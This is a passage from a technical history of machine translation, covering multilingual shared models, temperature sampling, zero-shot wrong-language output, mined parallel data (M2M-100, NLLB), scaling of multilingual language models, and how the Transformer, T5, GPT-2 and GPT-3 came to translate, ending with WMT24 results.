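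They went past 50 billion parameters with a mixture of experts. In this design, some layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small trained component called a router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The model can therefore store many more parameters while using about the same amount of computation per token. Different languages can also use different experts, so they compete less for the same parameters.

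The separate models in these comparisons stayed the same size while the shared one grew, which gave the shared model an advantage. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) made a fairer comparison on four target languages in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*. Their 24-layer shared model averaged 21.23 when translating from English, higher than the ordinary separate models (20.90) but lower than deeper separate models (22.75).

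### How often to show each language

Oversampling, which Google had used in 2016, can also shift quality from large languages to small ones. The standard way to set the amount is temperature sampling. If language l has D_l sentence pairs, its share of the data is

p_l = D_l / Σ_k D_k

and the program draws it with probability

q_l = p_l^(1/T) / Σ_k p_k^(1/T)

where T is a number that developers choose, called the temperature. At T = 1 the sample follows the data. As T rises, the exponent approaches zero and the shares approach equality. (Arivazhagan and colleagues print the exponent as T, but their description fits only 1/T, the form that later work uses.)

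If one language has 1,000,000 sentence pairs and another has 10,000, the ratio is 100 to 1, so at T = 1 the smaller language supplies 1/101 of the samples, about 1%. At T = 5 the ratio shrinks to 100^(1/5), or 2.51 to 1, and its share rises to 1/3.51, about 28%. At T = 100 its share is about 49%.

But the small language still has only 10,000 pairs. In 1,010,000 samples, each pair comes up about once at T = 1, 29 times at T = 5 and 49 times at T = 100. The samples cover only 72% of the large language's data at T = 5 and 52% at T = 100. Google's scores for translation out of English show how this affects quality.

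| Temperature | 25 largest languages | 52 in the middle | 25 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 28.63 | 15.11 | 6.24 |
| T = 5 | 28.03 | 16.91 | 12.75 |
| T = 100 | 27.20 | 16.84 | 12.87 |

Raising T from 1 to 5 doubled the score of the smallest languages and lowered that of the largest by 0.6 points. Raising it to 100 lowered the score of the largest by another 0.8 points and barely improved that of the smallest.

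Repetition pays less and less because a sentence has less to teach each time it returns. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of how multilingual language models improve with size and data, fitted a formula for this. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model trains on D tokens of it, repeats included, then for D greater than U the data is worth

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

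distinct tokens, where λ is a constant estimated from the experiments. The first pass counts in full and each later pass counts for less. However long training continues, the total never exceeds U(1 + 1/λ). In their experiments, Hindi and Swahili already showed these diminishing returns.

### Output in the wrong language

Adding languages mostly helped zero-shot translation. Arivazhagan and colleagues compared their 10-language and 102-language models on six translation directions that had no training data, and the 102-language model scored higher in five. The score for Yiddish into German rose from 8.97 to 20.00, while the score for French into Chinese fell from 15.07 to 11.83.

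The scores were still low, often because the output was in the wrong language. Ha and colleagues had noticed this in 2016, and with a hundred languages it became the main problem. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked for German copied the French sentence. In another, it produced "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal." Only 36% of their model's zero-shot translations were in the language requested.

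Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, traced the fault to the training data. As in Google's two-direction model of 2016, the network could infer the target language from the source language. French input always came with English output in training, so the network could ignore the target-language token and produce English when a user asked for German.

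To test this, they measured the mutual information between the input language and the output language. It is zero when the input language gives no information about the output language, and it grows as one becomes a better predictor of the other. As it rose during training, zero-shot scores fell. They also followed the Chinese translation of one Russian sentence through training, and it began to include English words and ended up entirely in English.

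Ordinary test scores did not reveal failures in zero-shot translation. With larger training batches, zero-shot translation from French into German collapsed early in training, while almost all of the settings tested did equally well on the trained directions. A developer who checked only the trained directions would have picked a model that failed on the others.

Gu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to train the decoder alone for 20,000 steps before translation training, with zeros in place of the source sentence. The target-language token was then the only clue to the right language, so the network had to use it. The second was back-translation, which adds artificial sentence pairs to the training data and which Firat and colleagues had tried in 2016. Gu and colleagues made these pairs either by translating the English side of real pairs, as Firat and colleagues had, or by having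 the zero-shot model translate the other side directly. The table gives average scores for zero-shot directions among German, Spanish and French in European Parliament text, and among Arabic, Russian and Chinese in United Nations text.

| System | European Parliament | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no repair | 29.4 | 15.0 |
| Zero-shot, decoder trained first | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| With back-translation from the zero-shot model | 33.4 | 37.1 |
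| Two separate models, through English | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Shared model with real data for every direction | 34.4 | 36.8 |

With back-translation, direct translation roughly matched or beat translation through English. The advantage was larger when no single language could serve as a pivot. In one test, the only route from German to Dutch ran through English, Italian and Romanian. Translating through all three scored about 18.5, while an unrepaired zero-shot model scored about 24.

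Making artificial data in advance takes a lot of computation with 100 languages, because the 99 languages other than English have 9,702 translation directions among them. Zhang and colleagues made the data during training instead. For each real pair, their program picks a random third language, has the current model translate the target sentence into it, and trains the model to translate the result back. The early translations are poor, but the model still practices producing the language the token specifies. A few thousand training steps produced most of the effect.

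With back-translation, the share of output in the correct language rose from 36% to 86%, and the average zero-shot score rose from 3.97 to 10.11, while the score on the trained directions fell by about half a point. Extra capacity did not replace back-translation, since a model with four times as many layers and some parameters specific to each target language scored only 5.24 without it. With back-translation, the same model reached 14.08, close to the 14.71 it achieved by translating through English. Strictly speaking, this is no longer zero-shot translation, because the model has trained on every direction, though on some only with text that it produced itself.

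### Training data that bypasses English

Facebook's researchers took the more direct approach of looking for real sentence pairs between languages other than English. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) introduced M2M-100, a model that translates between any two of 100 languages, for a total of 9,900 translation directions. The researchers collected 7.5 billion sentence pairs covering 2,200 of these directions.

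Human translators never produced that much parallel text, so most of it had to be mined from the web. An encoder trained on many languages turns each sentence into a vector, and sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors whatever their language. A search program looks for close matches across languages, which become candidate translations. Filters then discard poor candidates, such as pairs in which one sentence is more than three times as long as the other.

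Searching every language pair would have taken too much computing and yielded little for pairs such as Icelandic and Chinese. The researchers therefore sorted the languages into 14 groups, mostly by family and partly by geography, and searched all pairs within each group. They also chose one to three bridge languages per group, such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil for the languages of India, and searched all pairs of bridge languages. They still matched every language with English. In a test on 50 languages, this plan averaged 17.2 BLEU, against 16.3 for a plan of the same size that combined the English pairs with randomly chosen ones.

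To see what the new data contributed, they trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter network twice, once on everything and once only on pairs with English.

| System | Into English | Out of English | Between other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 27.9 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Shared model, English pairs only | 31.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| The same model, translating through English | – | – | 10.4 |
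| Shared model, all data | 31.2 | 24.1 | 15.9 |

The extra directions did not hurt translation to and from English, even though they made up 98% of the directions and 74% of the data. Between other languages, direct translation scored 5.5 points higher than translation through English, whereas in Google's 2016 tests it had scored six points lower. Even in directions for which the researchers had found no data, the model trained on all the data scored 18.5, compared with 12.4 for the model trained only on pairs with English, which translated through English. The final version had 15.4 billion parameters, some of them reserved for particular groups of languages.

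In 2021 a multilingual system won at WMT for the first time. *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (Tran, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which was entered in 14 directions, between English and Czech, German, Hausa, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. It ranked first in ten of them by automatic scoring and averaged 2.0 BLEU points above the previous year's winners. Several of these languages have plenty of training data, and in 2019 such languages had lost the most quality from sharing a model. But the entry was heavily tuned for the competition. It combined several large models, trained them further on news and added a step to choose among candidate translations. The result showed that sharing a model across languages need not lower the quality of a top system, given enough capacity, but it did not show that one ordinary shared network would have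 won.

### No Language Left Behind

A year later the company, by then called Meta, doubled the number of languages. *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB Team, 2022) describes a system for more than 200 languages, or about 40,000 translation directions. Many of them had hardly any parallel text and no good way to test a translation.

The team first commissioned Flores-200, a test set of sentences professionally translated into every language in the project, so that researchers could score translation between any two of them on the same content. For training, translators produced a small starter set in 43 languages. The team also built software to identify the language of a web page, which is hard for languages with little text online. Its new mining method found hundreds of millions of sentence pairs for low-resource languages.

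The largest model used expert layers, which add capacity for languages with plenty of training data. They also make it easier to overfit languages with little data, as Google's wide model had done, so much of the team's work on training methods went into reducing overfitting. Meta reported BLEU scores 44% higher on average than the previous best. Where scores are low, a gain of that size can be modest in absolute terms, such as a rise from 10 to 14.4. The team also released smaller models, trained to imitate the large one, for users without the hardware to run it.

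### A floor on error

All of these systems left some room for differences between languages, through target-language tokens, language-specific parameters or experts. A strict version of Weaver's universal language would instead require the encoder to produce representations that carry no trace of the source language. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020) proved in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* that this requirement can make translation errors unavoidable.

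Suppose that an encoder turns sentences from two source languages, say French and Sinhala, into representations, and a decoder turns these into English. Let d(P, Q) be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that the representations of French sentences and those of Sinhala sentences have distributions at most ε apart. Then

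Err_French + Err_Sinhala ≥ d(E_French, E_Sinhala) − ε

Here Err is the probability that the output differs from the correct translation, and E_French and E_Sinhala are the distributions of correct English translations from French and Sinhala.

The proof is for the case ε = 0, where the decoder receives the same mixture of representations from both languages. Its English output therefore has the same distribution, P, in both cases. The error rate for French is at least d(P, E_French), because a translator that is rarely wrong must produce nearly the right distribution of sentences. The same holds for Sinhala. By the triangle inequality, the two error rates add up to at least the distance between the two correct distributions.

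For example, the French texts might be parliamentary speeches and the Sinhala texts product reviews, with no English translation in common. The distance is then 1, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%, and the decoder gets at least half the sentences wrong in at least one of the languages. More data or computing power does not lower this bound, which holds even though a perfect translator exists. With many source and target languages, the error rate in the worst translation direction is at least half the largest such distance, minus ε/2.

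The theorem assumes that the decoder has access only to the representation, not the source sentence, and that each sentence has one correct translation, with any departure counted as an error. Most importantly, it assumes that the texts in the two languages differ in content. An encoder that captured meaning perfectly would give speeches and reviews different representations, which the requirement forbids. The theorem is therefore an argument against forcing representations to match regardless of content, not against sharing a network. Google's shared models of 2016 and 2019 did not require representations to match in this way.

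Zhao and colleagues also proved a positive result. They assumed that every sentence begins as a point in a common space of meanings, that meanings follow the same distribution in every language, and that each language has a reversible rule for turning meanings into sentences. Under these assumptions, the distance in the bound is zero, so the floor disappears. Under some further conditions on how smooth the rules are, a system needs parallel data only for enough language pairs to connect all the languages, directly or through others. For 100 languages, 99 of the 4,950 pairs can be enough.

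The guaranteed limit on a translation direction's error is proportional to the sum of the errors along the path that connects its two languages. If every language has parallel data with English, no path is longer than two steps, whereas a chain of 100 languages could need 99. This supports training around a well-connected language. But the result relies on the strong assumption that translation rules are reversible. English "you" violates it, because it can become either the familiar "tu" or the polite "vous" in French.

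### What an added language costs now

Since 2022, most research on the trade-off has used language models, which learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, rather than dedicated translation models. Researchers measure a model's loss, which is lower when it predicts better. The results show how well a model learns many languages at once, which matters for translation, but they do not measure translation quality.

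Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on data in more than 400 languages. For a model with N parameters that trains equally on K languages, with D tokens of each, they fitted

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

where L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid and the other letters are constants. The exponent φ came out at 0.11. Because it is positive, more languages raise the loss unless the model grows, which is the curse of multilinguality. The exponent ψ came out at −0.04. Because it is negative, each language needs slightly less data of its own when others are present, which is positive transfer.

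Both effects are mild. To serve four times as many languages without increasing loss, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total, which is 32% less data per language. The computing required rises 3.8 times, almost in proportion to the number of languages.

The choice of languages in the mixture also matters. The researchers scored how much languages helped each other in 1,444 pairings, measuring 80 directly and estimating the rest. A score of zero meant that a model trained half on each language needed twice the tokens of a single-language model to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. At equal shares, the typical pairing did some harm, with scores averaging −0.23 for languages with a common script and −0.39 for those with different scripts. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English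 was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help was reliably mutual only between close relatives.

Two papers from 2026 dispute that lack of capacity is the root of the problem. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues asked how many dimensions a vector space needs to preserve the relations between concepts in every language while keeping translations of the same concept closer together than different concepts. They attach a short vector for the language to a vector for the concept. The number of language vectors that can be kept a given distance apart grows exponentially with their number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. The proof shows that a good arrangement exists but not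 that training will find it, and it leaves out the parameters needed to store each language's words and grammar.

*ÜberWeb* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) makes the more practical case, using 13 languages. It found that many reported losses came from poor or badly mixed data and disappeared when the data for each language improved. Models trained on the curated text matched strong public ones on multilingual tests with a tenth to a quarter of the training computation. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and 13 languages need far less of a model's capacity than 200. But the conclusion is compatible with the scaling results, since noisy data would waste some of a model's capacity.

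In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested capacity more directly by training 64 models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, with between 1 and 32 experts per layer. They compared the same 12 languages after equal amounts of training text in each, which removes the doubt about Google's 2019 experiment, where adding languages also left less training time for the others. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss by 0.080 in models without extra experts and by 0.014 in models with 32, an 83% smaller increase. In repeat runs at one model size, the increase was 66% to 84% smaller. In the largest models, the added languages helped at first and hurt only later in training, much as sharing had helped most where data was scarce.

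Adding languages to a model can make it worse at some of the original ones even when its average performance on them is unchanged. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and trained it until its average loss on the original 50 returned to its earlier level. This took 1.92 times the computing, and the model was still worse than before on 32 of the 50. Returning every one of them to its earlier level took 2.32 times the computing.

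## 2017 to 2022: translation becomes one task of a general text model

The multilingual systems from Google and Facebook handled many languages but only translated. Their underlying method turns one sequence of tokens into another, so it also suits many other tasks, such as summarizing an article or answering a question. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers used methods developed for translation to build models that could perform many tasks, including translation.

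### The Transformer

The Transformer began as a translation network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the attention mechanism of the 2014 design but dropped its recurrent network, which processed text one word at a time.

In their network, every token in a sentence can draw directly on every other token. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

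Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. Softmax converts the scores into weights, as it did in the 2014 model by Bahdanau and colleagues. Dividing the scores by the square root of the key length, d_k, keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. Averaging ignores word order, so the network also adds a position-specific pattern of numbers to each token's vector.

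The older networks needed 100 steps in a row to process a 100-word sentence, because each state depended on the one before. During training, a Transformer layer processes all 100 words at once, which suits graphics processors because these chips do many calculations in parallel.

On the WMT test for English to German, the larger Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, against 26.36 for the previous best, a combination of several networks. For English to French, it scored 41.8 (41.0 in one passage of the paper), against 40.56 for the best earlier single model. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. For French, that was about a sixth of the computation used to train Google's 2016 translator.

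Vaswani and colleagues also tried the design on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Traditional parsers had grammatical trees built into them and could not be used for anything else. *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014) had shown that the tree could instead be written as a string. "The dog barked" becomes something like "(S (NP The dog) (VP barked))", where S marks the sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. A translation network can then learn parsing as translation from English into bracketed English.

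Researchers usually score parsers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the phrases a parser marks that are correct with the share of all correct phrases that it marks. The 2014 network scored 88.3 when trained on a small hand-annotated collection. A four-layer Transformer scored 91.3 with about 40,000 training sentences, and 92.7 with about 17 million more. The best specialized parser trained on the small collection scored 91.7, and the best result of any kind was 93.3. The researchers had tuned only a few of the Transformer's settings for parsing and kept the rest from translation.

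This was good evidence that the learning method was general, but not that a single trained model could be, because the parsing and translation networks could not do each other's tasks.

### Eight tasks in one network

In the same month, seven of the Transformer's eight designers published an attempt to train a general model. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained a single network, MultiModel, on eight tasks at once. It recognized speech, classified photographs, wrote captions for them, parsed English sentences, and translated English to and from German and French.

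Sound, pictures and text come in different formats, so a small network for each format converts the input into a sequence of vectors, and a shared network does most of the computing. All the text tasks use the same conversion network and vocabulary. The decoder starts from a command token such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree". This extends Google's target-language token to tasks other than translation.

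The researchers compared the joint model with versions of the same network that they trained on one task each.

| Task | Measure | Trained alone | Trained on all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Tokens correct | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing | Trees entirely correct | 11.7% | 14.5% |
| English → German | Tokens correct | 71% | 72% |
| Classifying photographs | Images correct | 67% | 66% |

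The joint model did better than the single-task models on tasks with little data and about the same on tasks with plenty, much as low-resource languages gain most from a shared translation model. But the joint model had 240 experts in each expert layer, compared with 60 in the single-task models, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity rather than from training on the other tasks.

The oddest result came from training on parsing and photographs together, which raised the share of entirely correct parse trees from 11.7% to 12.7%, although photographs contain no grammar. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that the two tasks share some basic computations. That is possible, but a gain of one percentage point is weak evidence for it.

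MultiModel also performed well below specialized systems. It scored 21.2 BLEU for English to German, against 26.0 for the best system in the comparison, and 30.5 for English to French, against 40.5. When labeling photographs, it had the right label among its top five guesses 86% of the time, against 95% for the best system. The researchers had done little tuning and expected the gap to narrow. DeepMind returned to the idea in 2022 with Gato, which added tasks that involve acting, such as moving a robot arm.

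### Every task as text

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, avoided separate formats by working only with text. Their model, T5, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, and a few words at the start of the input specify the task. For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the desired output is "Das ist gut." For a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the input contains both sentences, and the output is a word such as "entailment". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that T5 also produces numerical answers as text, by writing the characters that spell the number. If the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, the model might write "3.8".

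T5's training has two stages. In the first, software removes short stretches of ordinary text and the model learns to fill them in. For example, the software might remove "left late" and "fog" from "The ferry left late because of fog". The model then receives "The ferry A because of B", where A and B mark the gaps, and learns to output "A left late B fog". The second stage is fine-tuning on examples of particular tasks.

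The text for the first stage was about 750 gigabytes of English web pages. To exclude computer code, a filter removed every page with a curly bracket. A language detector kept only pages that it classified as English with at least 99% probability. Although T5's format could express any text task, the model therefore had to learn German, French and Romanian almost entirely from the WMT sentence pairs in the second stage.

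T5's prefix does the same job as the target-language token of 2016. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), describe the common principle. A system for one task estimates

p(output | input)

and a system for many tasks has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

because the same input can call for different outputs. An English sentence might need a German translation, a French one or a grammatical tree. In Google's translator the task is a single token at the start of the input, and in T5 it is a phrase there. Both models learn in training what the signal means, and neither design blocks the wrong kind of output, so T5 can write a word that is not among the permitted labels.

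Unlike a target-language token, which means nothing until developers train the model with it, a prefix consists of ordinary words. The words "translate" and "German" also occur in other text, so a model could in principle follow an instruction that was not in its training data. T5 made little use of this, since it trained with a small set of fixed prefixes. For such a model, "translate English to German" may work as one long token. Replacing "German" with "Italian" would not produce good Italian, because T5 had almost no Italian training data.

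### Predicting the next word

T5 still needed labelled examples for each task, and people have to collect those. Radford and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried to do without them. Their model GPT-2 is a Transformer that trains only to predict the next token of a text. If the tokens are s₁ to s_n, the model estimates

p(s₁, …, s_n) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_n | s₁, …, s_n₋₁)

This is the 2014 decoder's formula without the source sentence. The training text needs no labels because it contains the right answer to each prediction. A page of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 training examples.

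Predicting the next word can teach a model to translate because ordinary text contains demonstrations of tasks, including translation. For example, GPT-2's training data included the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" followed by its translation, "Patented without government warranty". A model that has learned something about how French corresponds to English will give those English words a higher probability. Since training rewards better predictions, it also rewards learning to translate, at least a little.

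The researchers also made this argument in theoretical terms. Suppose a text consists of an instruction to translate, an English passage and its French translation. Ordinary translation training measures how well a model predicts the French, while next-word training measures how well it predicts the whole text. A model that predicts the whole text as well as possible therefore predicts the French as well as possible. The argument holds only for a perfect predictor, though, and in the team's early experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly from next-word training than from labelled examples.

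GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. OpenAI removed pages that were not in English, but about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000 of the text, remained inside English pages. Earlier systems that learned French translation without parallel data had used around 500 times as much French text.

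Researchers tested GPT-2 on translation by giving it several sentences, each joined to its translation by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign. It scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French to English because it was already good at writing English, but the best system trained without parallel data scored 33.5. GPT-2 was not useful as a translator, but its developers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to keep French out of its training data.

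Summarization was similar. The researchers put "TL;DR:", internet slang that introduces a summary, after a news article and let the model continue. The resulting summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. But the score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers left out "TL;DR:", so it did prompt the model to summarize, although nobody had trained the model to respond to it that way.

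### Learning from the prompt

A year later OpenAI built GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI no longer filtered out non-English text, but 93% of the words in the training data were still English. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets, using in-context learning instead of fine-tuning.

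A prompt for translating Portuguese into Spanish might look like this:

> Translate Portuguese into Spanish.
> Onde fica a estação? = ¿Dónde está la estación?
> O trem está atrasado. = El tren está retrasado.
> Quero dois bilhetes. =

The model processes this as an unfinished text and estimates what comes next. In the earlier examples, a Spanish sentence with the same meaning as the Portuguese one follows each equals sign, so a Spanish word has a high probability here. Attention lets the model use both the earlier pairs and the new sentence. "Quiero" is likely to come first. Software adds it to the text, and the model predicts again, producing "dos" and then "billetes". The earlier examples end with a full stop and a new line, so the model predicts those next. The software then stops and returns "Quiero dos billetes."

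If the prompt instead omits the first line and has "pergunta" (question) and "afirmação" (statement) on the right-hand sides, a model with the same parameters will probably continue the same last line with "afirmação", classifying the line rather than translating it. The examples specify the task, as the target-language token or T5's prefix did, but a user can write examples for a task that the developers never considered.

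OpenAI's researchers call a prompt with only an instruction zero-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with several examples few-shot. In translation research, "zero-shot" instead means that the training data had no examples of translation between the two languages. GPT-3's training text may well have contained such examples, even for the language pairs it was tested on with zero-shot prompts. The table gives GPT-3's BLEU scores on WMT tests.

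| Direction | No examples | One example | 64 examples | Best earlier system without parallel data | Best system trained on parallel data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French → English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| German → English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 40.2 |
| Romanian → English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 39.9 |
| English → French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 45.6 |
| English → German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 41.2 |
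| English → Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 |

With 64 examples, GPT-3 averaged 39.8 BLEU translating into English and 27.8 translating out of it. The multilingual translators had also done better into English, but GPT-3's gap was much larger, as expected given how much of its training text was English. Its lowest score was for translation into Romanian. The researchers suspected the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because they had reused it from GPT-2 and it was suited to English.

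GPT-3 appears to match or beat systems trained on parallel data when translating into English. Its developers doubted this comparison because they did not know the translation literature well, and the best French-to-English result they had found dated from 2014. GPT-3 was 11 to 18 BLEU points behind the best systems trained on parallel data when translating out of English. General-purpose models did not overtake dedicated translation systems until after 2022.

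One example sentence pair in the prompt raised GPT-3's Romanian-to-English score from 19.9 to 38.6, and 63 more added less than a point. Since one sentence pair isn't enough to learn Romanian, the model must have acquired nearly all of its Romanian in training, and the example mostly made clear what kind of output to produce. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI left open whether in-context learning is learning or only recognition of a task from training. For translation it looks mostly like recognition, but that explanation is harder to apply to other tests, in which GPT-3 had to use an invented word correctly after a single definition.

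GPT-3's abilities were also uneven. It answered 71.2% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, more than any fine-tuned model that also worked without looking anything up. But when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, as a good translator constantly has to, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

### Accidental translations in the training text

Developers had not given GPT-2 or GPT-3 translation as a task, so the ability may have emerged from reading each language separately. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) checked this explanation for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens of training text.

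The researchers first used software that labels the language of each token to find passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages. These made up about 1.4% of all passages. Of 100 sampled English–French passages, 20 contained translations and another 20 contained related content, such as a summary or paraphrase. Most of the rest contained unconnected text from the same web page, foreign names and references, or people switching languages in conversation. The researchers then used sentence vectors to look for matching sentences, much as Facebook had done to build M2M-100. They found at least one translated sentence in 0.34% of all passages, and more than 30 million sentence pairs in total, with at least thousands for each of the 44 languages. The true number is probably higher, since they searched only for whole sentences paired with English.

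These pairs were good enough to train a translation system. An ordinary translation network trained on 3.3 million French–English pairs from PaLM's training text scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 when trained on the same number of WMT pairs. IBM's 1993 statistical system had learned from about half as many pairs.

One of the most common formats for the accidental translations was a language name and a colon, such as "French:", which is also how researchers usually prompt a language model to translate. For many languages, the label was often in the language itself, such as "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues used labels in the target language in prompts without examples, the share of PaLM's output in the right language rose from 69% to 97% for translation out of English. Quality rose by 14 points on chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on matching character sequences. With five examples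 in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. As with the multilingual translators, much of the apparently poor translation was output in the wrong language.

To find out how much the accidental translations mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. The table gives average BLEU scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
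|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points without examples in the prompt and by 5.9 with five. The larger model's score fell by only 1.8 and 3.0. The filters missed some translations, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models need fewer translations or learn more from the ones that remained. An 8-billion-parameter model that was supposed to have only English training text still scored 17.3 without examples in the prompt, though it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

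Nobody set out to teach these models to translate, but they learned from translations that millions of people had put on the web, as part of their training to predict the next word. This weakens the claim that translation appeared without examples, though it hardly affects the claim that one model can do many tasks. It also suggests that next-word training works best for tasks that people have often demonstrated in writing.

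Later experiments support this for small models. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing all documents that mixed languages, about 2% of the total, cut the average translation score from 22.3 BLEU to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2, while restoring the much larger number that mixed languages without translating raised it only to 12.4.

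Trained without bilingual documents, the English–German model wrote German only 44% of the time when asked to, down from 87%. It also lost details, leaving "immediately" out of a sentence about student grants and translating "kids" as "Familie" ("family"). But scores on tests of reasoning and reading in several languages changed little. Models can apparently learn to work in two languages from separate texts, while accurate translation depends much more on seeing both languages side by side.

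In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) tested whether sentences have to appear next to their translations. They added Indonesian–English and Chinese–English translations to mostly English text and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters. One model had each sentence next to its translation, and another had the same sentences with the English ones shuffled. These are the models' BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

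| Training text | English → Indonesian | Indonesian → English | English → Chinese | Chinese → English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added translations | 2.60 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Added, but shuffled | 3.31 | 13.90 | 3.76 | 2.69 |
| Added side by side throughout | 31.80 | 33.66 | 23.21 | 12.51 |
| Added side by side at the end | 41.51 | 39.08 | 32.61 | 15.20 |

The two middle rows use the same sentences, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from placement. The team trained each model only once, but differences of 10 to 28 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Models trained in only one direction could not translate in the other.

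Qorib and colleagues also found that a model shared across directions translated worse than a model trained for one direction, but that a better prompt could mostly close the gap. Without examples, their all-direction model scored 35.91 from English to Indonesian, while a model trained only for that direction scored 44.19. With five examples, the scores were 41.51 and 44.32. Much of the shared model's disadvantage therefore came from difficulty identifying the task rather than from a lack of ability to translate.

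In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model learns to translate during training. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, without deliberately adding translations, and tested 200 snapshots of it on translating single words. At first the model mostly copied, either from the examples in the prompt or from the word to be translated. At the peak, copying accounted for 56% of its output. Copying sometimes gives the right answer, as with Spanish "incorrectamente", which is the same in Portuguese. But when asked for the French for German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model copied the first three letters and wrongly wrote "irréparable".

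After training on about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, such as words translated into a different script, and from then on it copied less and less. By the end of training, it translated 32.1% of the words correctly. Its training text also contained a small number of accidental translations.

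## 2023 to 2026: general-purpose models overtake dedicated translators

WMT's yearly comparison, in which people judge the translations, shows how general-purpose models closed the gap that GPT-3 had left in 2020. The subtitles of its reports trace the progress of these large language models (LLMs), from "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet" in 2023 to "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet" in 2024 and "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" in 2025.

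### What the human judges found

In 2024, 28 teams entered systems in the WMT24 general translation task for up to 11 language pairs, and the organizers added translations from eight general language models and four online translation services. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the best system overall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that the organizers had added. It finished in the top group for nine pairs, compared with eight for the best team entry, from the translation company Unbabel. Most of the teams had also used a language model, usually by fine-tuning it for translation.

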